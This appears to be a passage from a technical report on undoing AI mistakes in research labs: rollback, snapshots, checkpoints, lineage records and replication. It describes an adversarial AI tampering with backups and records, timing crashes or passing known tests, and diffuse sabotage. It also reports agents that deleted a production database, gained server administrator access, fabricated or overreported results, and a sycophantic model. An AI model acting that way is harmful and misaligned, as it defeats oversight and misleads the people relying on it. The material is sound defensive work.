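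In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, resetting an ordinary commit restored everything they measured. When the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the same command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. When a contributor had added a commit after the agent's, the command to go back one step removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's there. A simple guard prevented this by blocking the reset unless the agent's commit was still the latest.

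A snapshot is a copy of a whole file, disk or database at one moment. Restoring it undoes every later change, including those people want to keep. In one experiment, an agent edited small text files, and in some cases another writer then changed a different paragraph or the same line. Restoring the saved file removed the agent's edit each time, but it also erased the later work in all eight cases that had any. A rule that restored a file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit kept the later work but left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version, and removes only the agent's changes. This worked whenever the edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

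A merge compares text, so it doesn't detect whether later work depended on the mistake. If an agent removes a faulty grading script from the code, ten reports in other folders that used its marks will remain unchanged. The laboratory also needs a record of which results came from which version of the script.

Databases offer transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. A program can roll the changes back only until it commits the transaction. In one database tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested, every update committed before the tool returned an answer, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo. They could still restore the old value from a saved copy if the row had not changed since.

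In another of their tests, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo procedure deleted the table along with that row. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a check that only compared the result with the saved state would have passed. A check also has to confirm that legitimate later work is still there.

These experiments are small. The researchers picked cases to test particular claims, used synthetic files, and had the writers take turns rather than act at the same time. The results show ways undoing can fail, but not how often it fails in a working laboratory.

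### Sagas and compensating actions

A process that runs for days across several systems can't stay inside one transaction, because other users would have to wait for it to finish. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga for such cases in 1987. It splits the process into steps T₁ to Tₙ that each commit separately, and pairs every step Tᵢ with a compensating action Cᵢ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order, from Cⱼ₋₁ to C₁.

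Suppose an agent merges the filter, builds the filtered dataset, reserves processors and then launches the production run. If the launch fails, the saga cancels the reservation, deletes the filtered dataset and reverts the merge, in that order, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Deleting the dataset first would leave a reserved job waiting for data that no longer exists. Until the compensation finishes, other people can see and use the half-completed work, which a transaction would have hidden.

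*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts this to groups of agents. The system stores each step's inputs, outputs and compensating action outside the agents' working memory, along with a graph of which steps depend on which. After a failure, the graph shows which later steps need attention. In the filter example, it could show every report that relied on the faulty grading script.

Restarting from the beginning often wastes completed work. For cases where a user changes the instructions while an agent is working, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) propose in *Revisable by Design* that the agent go back to just before the earliest hard-to-undo action that conflicts with the new instructions. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this produced results about as good as a full restart and threw away 14.6 times fewer completed steps. They also prove that if an agent has already done something irreversible that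 conflicts with the new instructions, no algorithm can satisfy those instructions in full. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but the resulting advice, to build tools with an undo function and leave irreversible steps until last, is sound.

### Rollback systems for agents

Several research systems now build recovery into the agent's working loop. They restore quite different things.

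| System | What it restores | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | Completed steps, through compensating actions | Whether plans kept to their constraints in four planning problems |
| STRATUS | The settings and resources of a cloud service | 9 of 13 faults repaired, against 3 when retrying without undo |
| POLAR | Nothing; it blocks actions that lack a good way back | Better task scores in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain |
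| DeltaBox | Files and the memory of running programs | 1.86 milliseconds for an average rollback |
| AgentRewind | Files in the workspace and the agent's own context | 87.8% of tasks completed, against 62.2% without it |

Resetting only an agent's files can leave them inconsistent with running programs, which keep what they have already read in memory. A Python session, for example, may keep using a function that the reset removed from disk. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) solves this by saving files and memory together. The system freezes the current layer of files and puts an empty layer on top for new changes, so it can go back by switching layers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the running program, from which it can start a duplicate. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds and happens while the language model is producing its next step. A baseline that copied the files back and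 repeated the agent's earlier actions took 14.2 seconds to restore a state. At DeltaBox's speed, a laboratory could save the state before nearly every action.

AgentRewind also restores the agent's context, the text of its instructions, actions and results so far. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the system on 82 long engineering tasks. In one task, the agent had to repair a library for astronomical data while preserving six deliberately broken test files. The agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote the broken files with valid ones. Without rollback, it made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. When the agent started over for each attempt, it got the files back but lost the finished repairs, and failed 26 times. With AgentRewind, it returned to the moment before the bad command, kept the repairs and finished the task.

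The gain seems to come from undoing the damage as well as from trying again. Switching off only file restoration cut the success rate from 87.8% to 43.9%, which is lower than without AgentRewind. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in agents that repair cloud services. The system fixed 2 of 13 faults with a single attempt, 3 when it retried from where the last attempt had ended, and 9 when it undid each failed attempt before retrying. The sample was small, and the model, GPT-4o, is now old, but much stronger agents still struggle with this kind of work. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test with 20 operations tasks, GPT-6 Astra reached 65%, and repairs that did not last were among the common failures.

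STRATUS decides when to undo changes by computing a severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service targets and unhealthy machines. It allows up to 20 commands per attempt and keeps the result only if severity is no higher than before. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state. Every command needs a matching undo, so the system moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them.

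Research has no comparable score. An incorrect figure of 4% raises no alert, so a system like STRATUS would keep the change. A score can also improve for the wrong reason. In eight tasks from a second benchmark, STRATUS cleared the fault by restarting parts of the service. This worked because the faults were artificial and did not survive a restart, whereas real faults often would.

Before an agent acts, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) searches for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed one. People have rated in advance how well each undo action works, from 0 to 1, and the sequence gets the rating of its lowest-rated step. If the steps rate 0.95 and 0.5, the sequence scores 0.5. POLAR blocks the proposed action if the sequence scores under 0.80. On simulated airline bookings, the small model Qwen3-8B improved from 0.35 to 0.46 in average task score, while the stronger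 Qwen3.5-27B dropped from 0.66 to 0.54. One possible reason is that blocking helps an agent that often acts wrongly and hinders one that usually acts well, though the experiment can't establish this. Task scores also don't measure how much harm the blocking prevented.

Easy rollback can obscure how many attempts a research result took. AgentRewind lets an agent carry a note about the failed attempt back to the earlier state, which is a large part of why it works. But if an agent tested forty filters and rewound between tests, its final context would contain only the last test and its own notes on the others. The laboratory therefore has to log the abandoned attempts separately and count them when it judges the result.

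Most work on agents with lasting memory includes no rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and found some form of rollback in 27, compared with 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include three kinds of rollback: correcting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and reversing an effect on the outside world, which the survey describes as rarer still. The survey also notes that systems seldom revise what they derived from a fact when they correct it. If the laboratory withdraws the 4%, agents may still have it in their summaries and notes and keep planning around it.

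### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, the agent had run into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realized how much the token allowed it to do. The Verge advises some caution, since part of the account comes from the chatbot itself.

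The backups were on the same volume as the live data. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Railway's interface let a single call delete both without confirmation. The agent had been working on a problem in staging, the test version of the service, but the token it used also worked on production. PocketOS had to start rebuilding its records by hand. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. The Verge reports that the data was eventually recovered.

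No one has suggested that the agent meant harm. The company had recorded its earlier state, as the R1 class requires, but the record was lost along with the original data. This is a common-cause failure. With a backup on a separate volume under a separate token, the same mistake would have caused only a short interruption. The founder, Jeremy Crane, also blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's decision. He seems right, because a tired engineer with the same token could have done the same damage.

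### Rollback against an adversary

Rollback works well for honest mistakes when someone notices them soon and the saved state is intact. An adversarial AI would have reason to delay detection and damage the saved state. If a careless agent can destroy the backups by accident, an adversary with the same access can do it on purpose, and that access can grow, as it did when the July agents at OpenAI gained administrator control of a shared server. An adversary might also leave the backups in place but tamper with their contents, and people would discover the tampering only when they needed the backups.

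Backups cannot undo a disclosure. If an agent publishes confidential training data, the laboratory can change leaked passwords and ask websites to remove the files, but the disclosure is still rated R4.

Steps that are harmless one at a time can also combine into something irreversible. Reading a private file is R0, and so is looking at a web page. But requesting a page sends information to the website, so an agent that does both may disclose what it has read. If a sequence is classed by its worst step, this one would still be R0.

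Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard against such combinations on 2,158 recorded agent runs. Once an agent has read data, the guard treats any action that can send information outside as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. In 949 of the runs, the data contained planted hostile instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29. The guard would have paused that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that requires approval for every write would have paused it in 18. The guard did better only because it treats web reads as a possible leak. When the researchers modeled them as ordinary reads, it also would have paused the action in 18.

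In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule. Of the 770 that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request, and people who get that many requests may stop reading them. The runs all come from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a replay can't show what an agent would have done after a pause. The attacks also came only from outsiders who had planted text. An adversarial AI that knows the rule would be a harder test, and nobody has yet run the guard against one.

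Diffuse sabotage is harder still to roll back, because the laboratory needs to know which changes to undo. Suppose agents make 50 changes a day and deliberately weaken one in a hundred. After 200 days, the project contains 100 bad changes among 10,000. If reviewers can't tell which ones are bad, restoring the version from the first day removes all 100, but also the 9,900 sound ones. The project is then close to unrecoverable, even though version control makes each change R1.

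If a laboratory keeps daily snapshots for 30 days but takes 40 days to detect damage, every snapshot it has already contains the damage. Anthropic's sandbox incidents went unnoticed for up to seven months, so keeping snapshots for a month would not have been enough. The laboratory has to keep snapshots for longer than the longest detection delay it expects, at least for the data and code behind its major decisions. It can thin out older snapshots, for instance by keeping only one a week after the first month.

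### Protected storage and rehearsed recovery

Saved states should be kept in storage that no agent can change or delete, under a separate account whose credentials no research job holds and in a service that blocks deletion until a fixed date. The agent shouldn't decide what to save, either. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design in which a separate process that the agent cannot modify saves the state before any destructive action. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, an action that relies on a saved copy counts as restorable only after the system has confirmed the save. When they made the save fail in their file tests, the system withheld the edit.

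This is compatible with the R1 condition that someone must have the authority to write the old state back. Recovery only requires reading the saved state and writing to the live system, so nobody needs permission to alter the saved state. A separate recovery program can restore the old state when an agent or a person requests it. The program should first save the current state, because restoring an old snapshot can destroy good work. The laboratory can then undo a mistaken or malicious restore.

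The only way to know that a backup works is to restore from it. To rehearse this for the filter project, staff could damage some documents in a copy of the training data, let other work on the copy continue for a day, and then recover the damaged documents. They would compare the recovered documents with the originals byte by byte, check that the day's legitimate changes had survived, and train a small model to confirm that the restored data still works. They would also time the recovery, since one that takes 30 hours may be too slow for a service that other teams depend on.

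The laboratory should repeat its rehearsals, because tokens expire, formats change and people move data. If it holds one every month, a broken backup can go unnoticed for almost a month. People should run each rehearsal themselves and pick the snapshot at random on the day, so that an adversarial AI can't keep only the tested snapshot intact.

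## Going back to an earlier model checkpoint

A laboratory that finds a fault in a model can sometimes return to a checkpoint saved before the fault appeared. Restoring the files is easy, but it is harder to have kept an old enough checkpoint and to find everything the faulty model has affected in the meantime.

### What a checkpoint has to contain

The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are enough to run a model but not to continue training it. Developers train most large models with an optimizer such as Adam, which keeps running averages for each weight and uses them to compute the next change. Resuming training also requires this optimizer state, which *DataStates-LLM* (2026) notes makes up most of a checkpoint's size. In a common setup, the working copy of each weight takes two bytes, while its averages and a more precise copy take another 12. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion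 weights is then about 14 terabytes.

The run also has to resume in the right place. *SOLAR* (2026) describes a program that adjusts the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and rolls training back when it becomes unstable. The program restores the learning-rate schedule, the random number generator on each processor, and the position in the training data, as well as the weights and the optimizer state. To test this, the researchers disrupted a run by multiplying its learning rate by eight, then rolled it back. After the rollback, the run matched an undisturbed one to within 3 × 10⁻⁷ and read exactly the same data.

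Repeating a run from the start also requires the code version, the settings, the software libraries and the random seeds that determine the initial weights and data order. These are easy to lose. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild a published training run whose released checkpoints came without training settings. The researchers recovered the settings from old scripts but could not match the processor type or the exact library versions.

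Even a complete record doesn't guarantee the same result. In the same work, two training runs with the same starting model and seed matched for two steps and differed from the third step on. The seed doesn't control the order in which graphics processors add numbers, and the order matters because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A large training run does this kind of addition constantly on thousands of processors, and each difference affects the steps after it.

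Engineers can keep the order of operations the same in every run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes custom low-level routines that make training produce bit-for-bit identical results each time, and reports little loss of speed. PyTorch, a widely used training library, also has a deterministic mode, but it covers only one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

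After an honest mistake, repeating the training approximately is usually good enough, though the new model won't be interchangeable with the old one. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) found that small disturbances during training changed many individual answers but barely changed average accuracy. Exact repetition would be much more valuable against tampering, because an outsider could retrain the model, compare the files, and treat any difference as evidence of interference. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a mismatch doesn't prove interference if the training can't be repeated exactly. They suggest comparing files for the steps that do repeat exactly, such as data preparation, and relying on other evidence for the training itself.

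### How often to save

A training run on thousands of processors crashes often, and everything since the last checkpoint is lost. Saving more often reduces that loss but takes time from training. Let δ be the time it takes to save, M the mean time between failures, and T the interval between checkpoints. Saving costs a share δ/T of the time. A crash at a random moment loses half an interval on average, so crashes cost a share T/2M. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

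T = √(2δM).

Young published this formula in 1974. If saving takes 5 minutes and failures come every 24 hours on average, the best interval between saves, T, is √(2 × 5 × 1,440), or 120 minutes. Saving and redoing lost work then each take about 4.2% of the time. Saving either every 30 minutes or every 8 hours would raise the total from 8.3% to almost 18%.

The mean time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of processors, at least for jobs with more than 32, according to measurements cited in *SPARe* (2026). With four times as many processors, M in the example drops to 6 hours and the best interval between checkpoints drops to one hour. Laboratories use the rule. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same formula for Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model whose developers saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes.

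The formula assumes that failures are equally likely at any moment, which is not quite true even in ordinary operations. In the 504-processor run that *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes, operators often stopped jobs just after a save and lost only minutes of work, while unexpected failures could erase two or three hours of work.

The assumption fails for an adversarial AI, which has no mean time between failures because it can choose when to cause them. It could waste computing time by causing a crash just before each save, which would destroy a full interval of work instead of the half that a random crash destroys on average. But a crash is easy to notice, and the laboratory loses at most two hours. An adversary could do much more harm with a change that lets training continue normally. Each new checkpoint would include the change, so saving every ten minutes would only produce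 more bad copies.

### How long to keep checkpoints

Checkpoints, like snapshots of files, have to be kept for longer than it takes to detect damage. If a laboratory keeps checkpoints for 14 days and discovers on day 40 that something damaged the model on day 3, its oldest checkpoint is from day 26, after the damage. To have one from day 2, it would have had to keep checkpoints for at least 38 days.

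People who run supercomputers have the same problem with silent errors, which corrupt a calculation without stopping it. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), Aupy, Benoit and colleagues treat the delay before an error is detected as random, typically with an exponential distribution. If an exponential delay has mean μ, the chance that it exceeds a retention period W is e^(−W/μ). With a mean delay of 10 days, keeping checkpoints for 14 days leaves a 25% chance that no clean copy remains when someone finds the error. Reducing that chance to 1% requires keeping them for 46 days.

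If the laboratory can store only a fixed number of checkpoints, it has to space them further apart to cover a longer period. Ten copies made every two hours cover less than a day. Keeping every two-hourly copy of the trillion-parameter model for 46 days would take about 7.7 petabytes, but eight weekly copies take only 112 terabytes. Thinning out the older copies, as with file snapshots, therefore saves a lot of storage. Going back to a weekly copy can mean repeating up to a week of training, which is much less than starting again would require.

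The laboratory then has to work out which checkpoint is clean. *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015) notes that this problem would remain even with unlimited storage. If a test reliably detects the harm and the harm persists once it appears, staff can find where it began by testing the middle checkpoint and halving the range each time. Six tests are enough for 40 daily checkpoints. If the sabotage is diffuse or a bad habit develops gradually, there may be no sharp boundary between clean and harmful checkpoints.

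Aupy and colleagues also analyze a design that checks the state of the calculation before saving it. In their model, this removes the risk of having no good saved copy, because the check catches every error. No test of a language model is that reliable, and an adversarial AI that knows the test could pass it.

Going back to a clean checkpoint also doesn't remove the cause of the damage. If the cause was a faulty processor, resuming on a different one should be enough. If it was bad training data, the model will train on the same data again after a perfect rollback, so the laboratory has to change the data before resuming.

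### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes the model uncritically praising almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model fueled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

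By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The episode lasted about five days.

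The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Several checks had failed to stop the release. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small group of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

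The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also one of the new training rewards, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well in the tests too. This looks like a common-cause failure, although OpenAI doesn't describe it that way. Only the testers, whose impressions didn't come from those ratings, found a problem. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release evaluations and committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when the metrics look good.

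This rollback went well because the fault was an honest error, millions of people could see it, and the previous version was still available. But it couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice, and an adversarial AI would try to avoid behavior that users notice within three days.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Suppose the laboratory in the filter example used the filter in its production run and discovers on day 40 that the new model is more deceptive than the old one. It resumes training from a checkpoint saved before it applied the filter. By then, however, the faulty model has written 200,000 sample answers for use as synthetic (model-generated) training data. A smaller model has trained on these answers to imitate the faulty one, a process called distillation. The faulty model has also scored the documents that will train its successor. It reviewed some experiments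 too, after which the research team dropped a promising line of work.

Restoring an earlier checkpoint does not undo the effects of the later model's work. The laboratory still has to discard the answers, retrain the smaller model, score the documents again and reconsider the dropped research. Reconsidering the research may be the hardest, because a year later nobody may remember that the decision to drop it depended on the model's review.

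*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of this at OpenAI. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI investigated in November 2025 but found nothing alarming. Only after GPT-5.4 did it trace the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, that reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

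OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Its training data included many examples with goblins and gremlins, and it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product telling the model to avoid them. Returning to an older checkpoint of GPT-5.4 would not have fixed the problem in GPT-5.5.

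### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Staff could search for the goblins because they knew which word to look for. But some traits can pass between models through data that contains no visible sign of them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators. They then train a "student", a fresh copy of the same underlying model, on the remaining numbers without showing it the instruction. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it often names the teacher's.

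Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Code and written reasoning, like numbers, could carry a trait. When the teacher and student came from different underlying models, transfer mostly failed.

They also proved a limited version of the result, which helps explain why the shared starting point matters. Suppose training moved the teacher's weights away from the base by a small step Δ that lowered some loss L, such as one that favors owls. Let the matrix J describe how the outputs on the student's training prompts respond to small changes in the weights. If the student starts from the same base and takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that direction and Δ is |JΔ|², which can't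 be negative whatever the prompts are about. So imitating the teacher on numbers can't push the student away from owls, and usually pulls it a little towards them. The proof covers only one small step and doesn't show how strong the effect will be in a full training run.

Nief and colleagues later found that the effect can be fragile. They studied LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest for additions of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one setup, a student model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty.

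A trait can also remain when ordinary tests no longer show it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues passed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen models. Each generation was a fresh copy of the base model, trained only on numbers its predecessor generated. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first generation in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The untouched base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. With an empty system prompt, the tenth generation didn't mention them either, but its internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction on every test prompt. When the researchers added the tenth generation's shift to the base model, that model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, even with the empty prompt. The researchers chose two of the three first teachers because many of those teachers' answers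 passed the number filter, so these rates aren't typical of a random teacher.

The transferred trait may also differ from the one people test for. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), student models sometimes picked up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a way to detect and block transfer without knowing the trait in advance, but the researchers tried it only on one small model with LoRA.

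It is unclear how much this matters for a frontier laboratory. Most of the evidence comes from small models, harmless preferences and LoRA, and it is reassuring that the effect disappeared under full training. But the effect was reliable in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service trains them. A reasonable policy is to discard everything a bad checkpoint wrote if the next model starts from the same base, even when the text looks clean. Nobody can yet certify that the old answers are safe, and the restored model can write 200,000 new ones at a known price.

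### Records of what came from what

Before a laboratory can discard everything that came from a bad checkpoint, it has to find all of it. Lineage is the record of where data or a model came from, what changed it and where it went. Software developers already keep such records for programs, but Cesarano and Monperrus explain that models are harder to trace. A distilled model inherits from both its teacher and its training data, and a merged model inherits from every model that went into it. They also want the records to include decisions, such as the test score a model needed for release, because changing the required score can change which model is released.

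In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Nobody could withdraw them automatically, because no software linked the dataset to the models built from it.

For the faulty model in the filter example, the laboratory would need at least these records.

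| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The checkpoint before it, the data, code and settings used, and every copy |
| Dataset | Every model that wrote, scored, filtered or edited any part of it |
| Derived model | All its parents, including teachers, and any compressed versions |
| Research result | The models that ran, graded or reviewed the experiment |
| Decision | The results it relied on, the threshold applied and the person responsible |

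Staff can then start from the bad checkpoint and follow every link forward until they find nothing new. Links for scoring and reviewing are easy to forget because they leave none of the model's words in the product. For example, if the faulty model only chose which documents to keep, a search for its text would find nothing. The list of copies matters too. In July 2026, OpenAI found one more checkpoint in use days after shutting down the model family it belonged to.

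An agent working against the laboratory might alter these records, so each should include a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does. The systems surveyed in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) combine hashes with logs that allow additions but no edits, which makes later changes detectable. But a hash can't reveal a link that was never recorded. The storage system should therefore record every file a job reads or writes, so that the laboratory doesn't have to rely on the agent to report what it used.

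Outside large laboratories, records are often missing. Only about a third of the Hugging Face users surveyed for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) traced a model's lineage further back than its immediate parent. Researchers can partly make up for this by comparing the models themselves. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a statistical test that narrows a list of candidates to a set containing all of a given model's true relatives, with a chosen limit on the chance of missing any. The test can identify an undeclared copy or descendant only if it is on the list, and it can't find datasets that the bad model filtered or decisions that someone based on the model's review.

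## Having other agents repeat the work

A laboratory can undo a mistake only after someone has found it. One way to find mistakes is replication, or repeating a piece of research to see whether the result holds. In the filter example, a second group of agents could redo the experiment before the research lead decides on the production run. Agents make it practical to replicate work often, but a replication can reveal faults only in the parts of the work that it changes.

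### Four kinds of replication

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites earlier research on machine learning that distinguishes running the same code again, writing new code for the same method, and trying the method on another dataset. AI laboratories also need to test at another scale, because they develop ideas on small models and then apply them to large ones.

| Kind | In the filter example | Faults it can expose | Faults it can't expose |
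|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the same code | Train and test again with new random seeds | Invented figures, missing files, a lucky training run | Anything wrong with the prompts, the grading script or the data |
| Rewriting from the written method | Write a new filter and grading script from the report | Coding mistakes, steps the report leaves out | Mistakes in the method itself |
| New data | Use 500 prompts that nobody has used before | Leaked prompts, a filter that suits one set of prompts | A grading script that miscounts on any prompts |
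| Another scale | Apply the filter to a much larger model | Effects that exist only in small models | Bad prompts or a bad script, if the team reuses them |

The drop in the rate of deceptive answers from 12% to 4% is about 4.7 standard errors, but that figure only accounts for luck in the choice of prompts. If the rate also varies between training runs that differ only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the standard error of the difference rises from 1.7 to 3.3 points, and the drop is only 2.4 standard errors.

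Rerunning the code with new seeds would test for this kind of luck and also expose a figure an agent had made up. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Nihar Shah caught two research agents fabricating results when experiments went badly. The agents had also run an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome.

The more serious doubts concern the prompts, the grading script and data leakage (here, the test prompts influencing the filter's design). Rerunning the code tests none of these. For example, the filtered model might return a blank answer to 333 of the 500 prompts and still be deceptive at the old rate of 12% on the other 167, giving 20 deceptive answers. A script that counts blanks as honest would report 20 out of 500, or 4%, on every run. An agent that writes its own script might exclude the blanks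 and get 20 out of 167, or 12%.

Testing on new prompts would expose leakage. If an agent tries forty filters that all leave the true rate at 8%, the best of them will score about 5.4% on 500 prompts by luck, assuming the errors are independent. Anyone who tests the winning model on the same prompts will get about 5.4% again, but on new prompts the rate should return to about 8%.

A test at another scale is usually the most relevant to the research lead's decision, but it also tends to take the most compute. If the result doesn't hold at the new scale, the original figure may still be right, because a filter can work on small models but not on large ones.

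### A blind procedure

Before a replication starts, a person should write down the claim and the result that would confirm it. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues did this in *RECLAIM* (2026) for 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, then asked agents to reproduce them. For each paper, they chose the experiment that needed the fewest resources but would still support the main claim. They specified its settings, the metric, the reported value, the data that value covers and the score a replication had to reach.

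For the filter, the pass mark might be a drop of at least 4 percentage points on 500 new prompts, with blank answers counted separately. If the true drop is 8 points, a replication will miss this mark about 1% of the time through chance in the choice of prompts. A useless filter will pass less than 3% of the time. Differences between training runs raise both error rates, so the second team should train several pairs of models and report the average.

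An agent replicating a paper shouldn't choose its own targets. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026), an agent turned each paper's claims into targets and then tried to meet them. It matched all 158 recorded targets in 12 runs over four papers. But repeated runs divided the same paper into different targets, so the perfect score is hard to interpret.

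The second team should get the question, the written method and the training documents, but not the filter program, the grading script or the 4% figure. An agent that knows the expected answer may stop looking for bugs once it gets close, or may repeat the number. In nine of the 400 RECLAIM runs, the main failure was that the agent reported a number it had found in the authors' released files.

Withholding information also makes the work harder. Successful agents in RECLAIM often checked a rebuilt component against a number in the paper before spending much computing time on it. The laboratory can allow such checks without giving away the result, for example by telling the second team what share of documents the first filter removed. Withholding the method as well would probably go too far. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (2026) describes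 an experiment in which two agents got only the research questions behind unpublished papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, partly for weak experimental design. A failed replication with a design that weak is little evidence against the original claim.

The two teams need separate storage, with limits that the operating system enforces. The July agents at OpenAI found one another's notes in a shared package store, and an agent repeating the work could find the first team's script the same way.

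Someone other than the replicating agent should compare the results, using logs and raw outputs. Agents in RECLAIM reported 128 successes, while a separate grading model found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 overreported, with 43 successes against the grader's 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, with 19 against 27. The grader traced each number to the run that produced it and sometimes recalculated it from saved outputs. It agreed fairly well with human graders, with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

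A polished paper is a poor substitute for these records. *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a study in which 114 of 135 AI-generated papers had integrity defects. The study also pointed to the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

The laboratory should also reward a careful but failed reproduction as much as a successful one, or the second team will have a reason to keep adjusting its code until its numbers match the original results. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, a call for reproducibility papers, treats failed and successful reproductions as equally valuable.

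### Anthropic's two studies

Anthropic has published two studies in which agents did AI alignment research. Both include tests on new data and at another scale, so they show what such tests can add to a good first result.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered. If the teacher scores w, the student scores s, and the student would score c after training on correct answers, the share is

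(s − w) / (c − w).

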